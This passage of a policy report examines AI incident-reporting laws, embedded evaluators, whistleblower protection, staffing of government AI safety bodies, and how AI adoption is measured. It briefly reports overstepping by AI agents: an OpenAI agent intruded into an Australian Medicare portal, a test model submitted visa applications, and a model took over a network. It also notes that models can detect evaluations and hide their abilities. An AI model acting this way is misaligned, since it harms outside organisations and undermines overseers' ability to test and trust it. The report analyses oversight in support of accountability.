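California's law would almost certainly not have made OpenAI report the Medicare break-in, because nobody died or was injured, no catastrophe followed, and nothing in the public account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. New York's law will have much the same gap. California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Because those summaries cover possible catastrophes, they are unlikely to mention an incident at a statistics portal in Canberra.

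Europe's rules come closer to requiring a report. The code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and a similar intrusion into a European government's portal might qualify. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it wouldn't, because the agent apparently saw no personal data and did no lasting damage.

Australia's proposal is the only one of the four laws and proposals with a trigger that clearly covers its own case. Misaligned behaviour is a much earlier warning than a death, but it is also far more common, and a regulator that received a report every time a model ignored an instruction would get more than it could handle. A sensible threshold might be to require a report only when the model affected a computer system belonging to somebody outside the company.

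EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review asks officials to consider reporting requirements but creates no new duty and sets no start date. Developers would also have to accept outside evaluation of their models and keep disclosing their safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The reviewers also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese didn't directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

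The American task force has made the broadest demand with the least backing. Stan reports that its leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But companies can't tell from the warning how many days count as a delay. The reporting system that Emil Michael is building may make that clear.

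The size of the penalties matters as well. OpenAI spends $1 million in less than two days on searching its own records, so California's maximum fine is unlikely to matter to it financially, though a public finding that it had broken the law might still hurt it. Europe's maximum fine would be a serious loss for any developer. Congress could also remove both state laws, as the Senate draft from September would have done.

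All of these arrangements concern things that have already gone wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October that developers should also have to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A government with this information could see a risk growing before it caused an incident.

### Examiners inside the companies

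A company reports an incident only if it notices the incident and decides that it qualifies. An embedded examiner, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff, could check whether the company missed any incidents and whether it judged correctly which ones qualify.

Anthropic announced in an October 15, 2026 post, *An update on independent evaluators*, that six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, have access like that of Anthropic's own employees. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

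OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

On the published terms, Anthropic gives one organisation a wider view than OpenAI gives any of its four. A wider view is better for finding incidents, because nobody can design a narrow scope to include a problem they don't know about. For example, an assessor assigned to study a model's tendency to deceive might never open the log of a break-in. But four organisations with different methods are more likely to catch one another's mistakes, and a company is less likely to fall out with all of them at once.

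A company's right to redact is reasonable for an unpatched flaw or the details of a dangerous experiment, but "confidential information" could cover much more, including the fact that an incident took place. One remedy would be to let examiners give the full text to a government body with the right clearances and publish the redacted version. Another would be to mark every redaction with its reason, so that readers could at least see how often the company used this right.

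Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners work for a public regulator, and a bank can't lawfully make them leave. METR has access because Anthropic invited it. However, METR's reports are not secret, while bank examiners' reports normally are.

In August, an examiner of this kind with access to OpenAI's security records might have seen the Medicare entry and asked when the company planned to tell Australia. That question alone might have been enough to get OpenAI to tell Australia sooner, since the company now agrees that it waited too long.

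### The OpenAI dismissals

Examiners also need employees who will talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved this issue. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

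The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and which rules applied to it. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate rule about how staff share secrets with an evaluator, and an employee can break it while passing on something the evaluator ought to know. Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees who aren't sure what they may tell an examiner now have a strong reason to say less.

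Whistleblower protection addresses a problem that deadlines and examiners don't solve. A 72-hour limit starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, and often only its staff know when that was. If OpenAI had kept no record of August 12, an employee might have been Australia's only source for how long the company had waited.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes safety researchers. They must reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by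 clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators, so even if Korbak's account is entirely correct, the law might not have protected a conversation with METR. Legislators could fix this by listing evaluators that meet set security standards, and embedded examiners make the change more urgent.

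The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects people who report to their employer or a public authority, and sometimes those who go public, for example when an authority has failed to act. Its value to an employee in San Francisco is doubtful. Britain's lack of protection for AI whistleblowers was one of the ten gaps MPs listed in November.

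An employee who wins a retaliation case may still wait years for compensation and have trouble finding another job in an industry with so few employers. Companies may also break a legal duty to report, even when they face penalties. Hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, and the company concealed this for a year although many American states required it to notify the people affected. A jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

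### Comparing reported incidents with discovered ones

One way to measure how much companies disclose is to compare their reports with incidents that others found independently. Suppose that developers report 40 incidents in a year, while victims, researchers and journalists find 20, of which 15 are also among the 40. The developers have reported 75% of what outsiders found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total would be about 53. The true total is probably higher, because a company has more reason to report an incident that somebody else is likely to discover. A government could make the same comparison before and after a reporting duty takes effect to see whether the share rises.

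The Medicare case shows the limits of this method, because neither Services Australia nor, it appears, anyone else had noticed the intrusion. Embedded examiners could look for such cases directly by taking the runs that automatic monitors had flagged and checking how many of the serious ones the company reported, and how quickly. OpenAI's 29 days would be a useful baseline for the delay. Picking runs at random wouldn't work because such cases are too rare. OpenAI searched billions of runs and has notified something over 100 organisations.

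Some of the first official figures will come from California, whose Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous summaries of the incident reports it receives, starting in 2027. These may not help much, because the state's reporting requirement is so narrow that the office could receive no reports. Readers would then not know whether no incidents had happened or some had gone unreported.

None of this evidence tests the other half of the dispute, whether a company that must report incidents becomes less open about everything else. If Australia passes its law, its AI Safety Institute could test this by comparing what OpenAI and Anthropic share voluntarily before and after the reporting duty begins, such as early versions of models and results of failed tests. A sharp fall in voluntary sharing would be the best evidence yet for those who want to rely on trust.

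## Can a public body hire the experts it needs and stay independent?

Somebody in government has to understand the incident reports that companies send, whether reporting is voluntary or required by law. Judging whether the actions of OpenAI's agent on the Medicare server were harmless takes some training. Most people with this training work for AI companies or easily could. A safety body therefore has to recruit from the industry it judges, usually at lower pay.

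The work needs at least six kinds of expertise:

- Machine-learning engineers build the tests and get a model to perform at its best. Without them, a body may report that a model can't do something when the testers simply set it up badly.
- Cyber security specialists can tell whether a break-in on a simulated network would also work on a real one. Without them, a test result is little use to a bank or a power company.
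- Biologists judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work. To anyone else, confident nonsense looks as alarming as a usable protocol.
- Social scientists study what chatbots do to the people who use them. Engineers can check the answers, but they can't tell whether a teenager has become dependent on getting them.
- Statisticians work out how many trials a test needs, and whether a rise in reported harm is more than a rise in the number of users.
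- Lawyers write the access agreements and defend orders in court. A regulator without good ones will probably lose its first appeal, and an institute may sign away its right to publish.

A safety body needn't employ all the experts it needs. Other departments can lend it lawyers and statisticians, and the US Departments of Energy and Homeland Security have experts on biological and nuclear weapons. Machine-learning engineers are the hardest to borrow, because few departments have any to spare.

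### Money, staff and pay

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's operating budget for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million. Congress supplied $10 million, and the rest was one year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund, which covered only 2025 and 2026.

The table compares that budget with the sums people have proposed. The staff numbers are rough estimates, not official headcounts. They are based on IFP's assumption that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support. IFP's allowances for overheads, contracts and computing bring the total to about $454,000 per employee.

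| Annual sum | What it is | Staff it could pay for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | The amount in H.R. 9363, a House bill to establish CAISI in law | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre | 57 |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
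| $84 million | IFP's estimate for everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI | 185 |
| Nearly $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate | 220 |

Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, gave his estimate at a House hearing in July. He had earlier proposed a $100 million amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported the amendment.

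IFP's $84 million figure may be too low. It assumes that most tests can run for many years without major updates, so engineers can move to other work after building them. That assumption is optimistic for cyber security, where OpenAI's models beat Zero Energy within months of its completion.

Britain already spends close to IFP's figure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That looks too high, because American federal spending is about four times British public spending, so the matching sum would be a little over $300 million.

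The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. Only some of them supervise the developers of frontier models, because the office also promotes AI research and adoption. The total therefore doesn't show how many people could examine GPT-6.2 Astra.

Pay is a problem for all three. IFP's cost model uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. IFP expects senior researchers to need more, which special hiring rules allow. The British institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000, and the top of that range was worth about as much as the American salary. The AI Office hired many of its technologists as contract agents, on a scale that starts at roughly €50,000 a year plus allowances. An experienced researcher at a frontier company can earn several times any of these amounts.

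Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the July hearing that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". This is realistic, since a researcher who wouldn't accept a public salary for a whole career might accept one for two years. But many testers will then expect their next job to be at a company whose models they are testing.

### Can the testers keep up with the models?

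Higher pay won't help much if the models already surpass the expertise of anyone a government could hire. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) argues that this is starting to happen, and claims that the UK institute's own *Frontier AI Trends Report* "documents capabilities exceeding evaluator expertise".

The institute has found that models can match or outperform human professionals on some tasks. By December 2025 it had tested a model that could complete cyber tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. In biology, models gave better advice on failed experiments than experts with doctorates did. But these results don't compare models with the institute's own staff, and they don't show that models exceed the expertise of a whole team of evaluators.

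Testers also don't have to be better than a model to judge it when success is easy to recognise. Staff at the institute didn't need to outperform GPT-6.2 Astra to see that it had taken over the network. The concern is more serious in biology, where a new protocol may be impossible to judge without testing it in a laboratory. It is also serious when a model can detect that it is being tested and hides its abilities, because a government could hire many more experts and still not know whether the model had failed a test on purpose. Rost cites research in which models detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy.

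Rost also rates the institute on six measures taken from political theory. Its lowest rating is "failing", for the power to correct or stop an AI system, because companies can withdraw their cooperation. It is rated "adequate" on accountability and "strained" on legitimacy and resilience. One person assigned all the ratings, and Rost acknowledges that the paper's six cases can't separate the effect of more capable models from that of weaker institutions. The rating for correction would be the same if the models were much less capable, since it reflects the institute's lack of legal power.

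### Technical capacity in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a comparison of 24 countries, finds that they have made more progress in setting up institutions than in technical evaluation. About two-thirds have fairly stable arrangements for setting standards, but fewer than 40% have them for adversarial testing and safety audits, and about a fifth have them for controlling how models are deployed. The report attributes the uneven progress in research and testing to the need for specialist teams, tools and sustained investment.

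Researchers assessed each country on 22 indicators, using public evidence available by August 31, 2026. For each indicator, they answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a national safety institute exists, and gave the country the highest of five tiers (S, A, B, C and D) whose conditions it met. "Fairly stable" means tier S or A. They did not combine the tiers into an overall score or rank the countries. They warn that an arrangement may exist even if they found no public evidence of it.

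This method works well for finding governments that have no arrangements, but it reveals little about how strong other governments' arrangements are. The indicator for resources records only whether a government has published a dedicated budget or funding programme for AI governance, so $10 million counts as much as $80 million. None of the seven questions covers salaries, the number of specialists or protection from ministers. Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud are among the contributors, along with universities and nonprofits. The companies' involvement would matter more if the report had ranked countries, and others can repeat the work using the published criteria.

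### CAISI in 2026

The American centre, CAISI, shows how quickly a technical body with little legal protection can lose its independence. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) names him as Collin Burns. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned without public explanation in July, after three months. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting head. The centre still had no permanent director in early November.

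In June, between the two departures, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Hsiao (2026) relays this in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing an account based on several people familiar with the matter. The reported instruction came about a week after the president's order gave the NSA the leading role in assessing models' cyber capabilities.

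Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on June 26 in a letter to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. The objection is strong even on national security grounds alone, because companies can't act on warnings they don't see.

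In August, more members of Congress began asking about the missing reports. In November, the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is probably a little too broad, given the July estimate of Kimi K3's ability and the draft guidance on uplift, but the centre doesn't seem to have resumed publishing reports at its earlier rate.

The administration then brought the centre's leaders closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan in October for three senior officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report to the White House informally. On November 23, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would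 take over Cairncross's office until the Senate confirmed a new director. If the October plan still holds, the three testing officials will report partly to Clayton, who leads the government's AI task force.

There is a reasonable case for the move. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some people hope the centre will gain influence and money. In a crisis, a tester who can reach the president's advisers within an hour is more useful than one who must go through two layers of management. But those advisers can also suppress a finding that embarrasses them or a company they favour. Critics fear they will, though no public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result.

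Freedom-of-information law has not made up for the lost reports. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records on the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The national cyber director's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

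### Pressure from the companies

People who move from AI companies to a government safety body bring recent knowledge of how frontier models work, which the government badly needs. Geoffrey Irving, one of the British institute's first research directors, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But movement between the two can also let companies influence the body without giving it orders. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to give that developer the benefit of the doubt, even without a job offer.

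A public body can also become dependent on companies for computing. On IFP's assumptions, an $84 million budget would include less than $6 million a year for computing. OpenAI was spending that much in under two weeks on searching its own logs. A body with so little money for computing has good reason to accept free use of a company's servers, but the company may then be able to see which tests the body runs and prepare for the next round.

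Congress could also let companies help pay for the centre's work by passing the EPIC Act, which IFP supports. The act would create a foundation through which industry and charities could fund activities such as fellowships at NIST. But a fellow funded by OpenAI would have a conflict of interest when testing OpenAI's models. IFP also suggests borrowing staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers universities and some nonprofits but not commercial companies. This would avoid most of the conflict, but IFP thinks such loans supply too few staff to solve the problem.

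A minister can redirect a public body's work without changing its budget. Rost counts two changes to the British institute's mandate in its first 15 months, which left bias and wider social harms outside its scope. Such changes can waste expertise, because a sociologist hired to study discrimination has little to contribute to cybersecurity testing, and they make other sociologists harder to recruit.

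### Protecting the testers

A fixed term protects a director only if the law also limits dismissal. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term, but President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from the post in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The bureau had still released the figures because it publishes on a calendar announced in advance.

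Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, has stronger protection. A 2011 law requires it to publish at least two forecasts a year, so a chancellor who dislikes a forecast has to dispute it in public. The chancellor also needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss the office's chair.

A similar law could require an AI institute to publish its main findings within, say, 30 days of a model's release. The institute could withhold details that would help an attacker but would have to give a reason for each omission. This would have helped CAISI more than a fixed term, which would not have stopped Fall from resigning. It would also have made the reported instruction to stop publishing unlawful. As with other compulsory disclosure, companies might respond by sharing less. Parliament could start with a smaller duty, requiring the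 British institute to name companies that refuse it access to a model before release. Rost points out that nothing now requires the institute to tell Parliament or the public about such refusals. Publishing the names would reveal no secrets and would give companies a reason to cooperate.

Separate funding is harder to guarantee. H.R. 9363 would give the American centre a basis in law, so a secretary could no longer abolish it with a notice. Congress could still appropriate less than the bill's $20 million, however. Multi-year budgets would make it harder to punish the centre for a single report. A compulsory levy on developers would also help, if neither they nor the minister could change the rate at will.

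Conflict-of-interest rules work best for financial interests that testers already hold. American law generally bars federal employees from official work that affects their own financial interests, so an engineer who kept OpenAI shares couldn't test OpenAI's models. Selling the shares solves that problem. If the engineer steps aside instead, a small team with only a handful of developers to examine loses a tester for much of its work.

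The jobs staff take after leaving are harder to regulate. A two-year ban on joining any tested company would put off many of the people the centre most needs, because it would cover nearly every suitable employer. A shorter ban with pay would be more practical. Paying someone for six months at $195,200 a year would cost just under $100,000, about a fifth of what it costs to employ and equip a tester for a year on IFP's assumptions.

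## Can a public body see how fast consumer AI services spread?

A safety body's statisticians need to know how many people use each AI service and how quickly that number is growing. Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, monitors how Australians use AI across society and the economy so that regulators can understand the effects on families, communities and businesses as they emerge. The institute has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers but no statutory right to their user figures.

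Growth matters because a service can gain many users while a regulator is still reviewing it. The European Commission spent most of a year deciding whether ChatGPT's search function came under its strictest rules for online services, and over roughly the same period the official count of the function's EU users rose by about half. A new model can spread much faster than a new service, because when OpenAI adds one to ChatGPT, hundreds of millions of existing users can have it within days without signing up.

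People can also come to depend on a service that a government later wants to restrict. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but many users had grown attached to the model, and so many complained that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. A regulator that ordered such a withdrawal would face the same complaints, so a restriction would be much easier to impose at two million users than at 200 million.

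### What companies announce

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. OpenAI had announced 900 million in February. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported "more than 1 billion active users" at the end of July. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in early November, up 200 million in two months.

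If all of these are weekly figures, ChatGPT grew by about 2% a month between February and July and by nearly 10% a month in the autumn. A statistician couldn't tell how much of that acceleration was real, because OpenAI rounds the numbers and chooses when to announce them. "More than 1 billion" could mean 1.01 billion or 1.09 billion.

Rivals' monthly figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's weekly ones. Google reported more than 750 million monthly users of its Gemini app in February 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta AI had 1 billion. Somebody who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly counts. Many Meta AI users also come across the assistant inside WhatsApp or Instagram, which they installed for other reasons.

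Even a simple comparison with older technology depends on which launch date and user count are used. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, while BNN Bloomberg says six. Both can be right, because Facebook opened to students in 2004 and to the general public in 2006. Facebook's billion in 2012 was also a count of monthly users, while ChatGPT's is weekly.

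### The European count

The best-known legal requirement to publish user numbers is in the EU's Digital Services Act. At least every six months, a search engine must publish its average monthly active users in the EU over the previous six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If that average reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission can designate the service as "very large" and subject it to stricter duties.

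OpenAI has published such counts for ChatGPT's search function since it was new. The first two below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the count of about 159 million in April, while the Commission was still deciding on the classification.

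| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Change from previous count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | +269% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | +192% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | +32% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | +17% |

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These duties include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

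A six-month average understates the current number whenever a service is growing. Suppose that users double every T months and that the law averages over L months. The service had 2^(−t/T) times its current users t months ago, and averaging that over the whole period gives this fraction of the current number:

(T / (L × ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−L/T))

As an illustration, if users double every three months and L = 6, the average is 54% of the current number, so a service that reports 45 million users actually has about 83 million. A service that reports just under 45 million is not designated, and six months later its average is about 180 million. By then it has about 333 million users, roughly three-quarters of the EU population, so growth at this rate couldn't last much longer. The formula treats growth as continuous. If the average is taken over six monthly totals instead, it is 61% of the latest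 total, which would be about 74 million users, so the gap is large under either method.

ChatGPT's search function grew almost this fast in its first year. It averaged 41.3 million users over the six months to March 2025, just under the 45 million threshold. The counts before and after that one imply that users were doubling every 2.7 to 3.9 months, so the service would have had between about 67 and 82 million users by the end of March. On the same assumptions, it passed the threshold around January 2025, two years before the stricter duties will apply.

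The slow count caused only about a third of that delay. About eight months passed between January 2025 and the end of the first period with an average above 45 million. The Commission then took eleven months to designate the service, and OpenAI had four more to comply. One difficulty was deciding whether a chatbot could be a search engine, which monthly figures wouldn't have settled. The next designation of a chatbot should be quicker because the Commission now has a precedent.

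Averaging also understates the current number much less now that growth has slowed. At the growth rate between the last two counts, the current number would be roughly 200 million, and the reported 185.6 million is about 93% of that. The method is therefore least accurate when a service is growing fastest, which is when a safety body most needs the number.

A bigger problem today is that the count covers only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call these people "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users, since a conversation doesn't necessarily involve a search. They suggest that OpenAI may still have to assess the risks of the chat function as a "related system", but that would not produce a count of its users. A companion app that offers only private conversations with a chatbot is probably neither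 a search engine nor an online platform under the Act, so its maker may not have to publish a count at all.

The AI Act uses numbers of users differently, as grounds for designating a model as posing a systemic risk even though it falls below the computing threshold. Two of the seven criteria in Annex XIII concern users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. It can also consider the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

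These criteria could catch a small model that became very popular, but they work poorly as an early warning because the Act sets no timetable for counting either group of users. A person who chats without an account is not registered with the developer, and a firm that uses a model through another company's software may not be either.

### Asking businesses and households

Governments don't need a company's permission to run a survey. The US Census Bureau runs one of the largest on AI, with a sample of 1.2 million businesses. It contacts 200,000 of them every two weeks, reaching each business about every twelve weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that around 20,000 responded to each round in late 2025. The bureau publishes results quickly, releasing figures for the two weeks to October 4, 2026, on October 22.

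Survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and by the end of that period about 10% said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share rose at once to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to uses that the old question missed, such as marketing and administration. Several early papers had cited the low figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and a safety body that relied on those figures would have made the same mistake.

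The reworded question may still miss a lot of AI use. European statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask about each. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. The St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to American figures from early 2025 and predicted that 34% of firms would report some use, twice the share that the reworded survey found later that year. American firms may distribute AI differently across their business, but respondents can also easily forget a tool that the survey doesn't name.

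The reworded series has risen fairly steadily since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December to May, and 37% of firms with at least 250 employees did. The overall share had reached 24.6% by the two weeks ending October 4, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the bureau's data.

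The bureau then had to change the wording again to comply with the president's order on terminology. From October 19 it asked whether businesses used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether this would affect the results. The new wording seems to have made little difference in the first two rounds. The share was 24.2% and then 25.0%, and the old series had sometimes moved by more than a point between rounds. But two rounds can't rule out a small effect, and the bureau did not run the two wordings side by side.

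Surveys of businesses also measure something different from surveys of people. About 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighting firms by employment raises the share to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Allen compares the 18% with two other surveys from November 2025, in which 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work and 78% worked at a firm that had adopted some form of AI. These figures can all be right. The 18% would be useful for planning support for small businesses, but a body that wants to know how many people have contact with AI at work should start with the 41%.

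Consumer use gets less attention from official statisticians. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57% of American adults told the Census Bureau that somebody in their household had used AI in the previous two months. This figure doesn't distinguish a parent checking a recipe from a 14-year-old talking to a companion chatbot every night. The bureau collected the answers in June 2025 but didn't publish them until April 2026. It can publish its business survey within days of collecting responses, so at least part of the delay should be avoidable.

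The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people in Britain for its December 2025 trends report and found that a third had used AI for emotional purposes, such as support or company, in the previous year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. If the sample was representative, roughly two million adults use AI this way daily. A second survey of the same size could detect a rise from 4% to 6%, but a rise to 4.5% would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. The institute would need a much larger sample to measure monthly growth among daily users.

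### Counting from records of use

Developers can avoid relying on faulty memories by studying their own logs. The most detailed public example is *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for OpenAI. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and picked one message from each. Software removed personal details, and language models then sorted the messages by topic and purpose. No one on the research team read the messages.

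By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. In the year to June, daily messages grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion, and the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Surveys of businesses therefore miss most of what people do with ChatGPT. Use also grew relatively faster in low- and middle-income countries, which have less capacity to monitor it.

Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, or about 50 million a day at the volume of June 2025. This figure can't be compared directly with the third of British people who reported emotional use, because it is a share of messages rather than people. Someone who sends 200 messages a month and asks for comfort in two of them is part of the British third but adds little to the 1.9%.

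The sample leaves out several groups that a safety body would want to know about. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, people who weren't logged in, and those who had opted out of sharing messages for training. They also excluded business and education plans and deleted conversations. People may be more likely to delete a conversation about a crisis than one about a spreadsheet, so the study could understate sensitive use.

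One company's logs are a poor guide to how people use another company's service. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the study, compared with 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude in earlier research. Part of the difference comes from what each team counted, but the two services also attract different users. A government can't assume that people use a companion app the way they use either service.

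Microsoft has tried to measure AI use across companies and countries, using data from its own products. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of the year, up from 16.3% in the previous quarter. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the figures for some countries are regional averages. The measure covers people aged 15 to 64, so it excludes younger children.

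Microsoft's figures can serve as a rough check on OpenAI's. About 5.3 billion people are between 15 and 64, so Microsoft's 17.8% implies about 940 million users across all the services it covers. OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users. Both figures could be accurate only if nearly everyone who used any of these services used ChatGPT every week, or if many ChatGPT users were outside that age range. It seems more likely that OpenAI counts some people twice, for example on a phone and a laptop, or that Microsoft misses many users.

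Commercial firms also estimate website visits and app downloads, usually from panels of people who let software record what they do. A safety body can buy these estimates within days, including for small companies that publish nothing. The estimates are good for spotting an app that has suddenly become popular. But one person can make many visits, so visit counts don't show how many people use a service, and a small panel may contain hardly any users of a niche companion app.

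### Use that is hard to count

Some of the fastest growth may be in products that people don't think of as AI services, such as search engines that put AI summaries above their results and office programs that offer to draft replies. Microsoft's measure leaves out AI features inside other software, and survey respondents may not realise they have used one. The company that runs the product could count these users, but it has to decide whether somebody who scrolls past a summary has used AI.

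When a company builds an AI developer's model into its product through a programming interface, the developer can see how much text the company processes, but not necessarily how many people use the product. If a start-up's companion app grew from 10,000 to five million users, the developer would see the start-up's bill rise sharply before it knew that most of the new users were teenagers. Only the start-up would know how many users it had, and the company might be too small to appear in any official count.

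Open-weight models are the hardest to track. Websites that host the weights count downloads, but one download could go to a hobbyist who never runs the model or to a company that serves a million customers with it. A survey could ask people whether they run a model on their own computer, but it would miss most of the company's customers, who have no reason to know which model they are using.

### Faster counts and researcher access

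The simplest improvement would be to require a monthly user count from every AI service above a fairly low threshold, say one million users in the country. The count should cover the whole service, not only its search function, and give separate figures for minors and for major features such as voice. This would add little work for a large company, which already tracks its own numbers closely. A smaller company could instead be required to notify the safety body only when its users double within three months.

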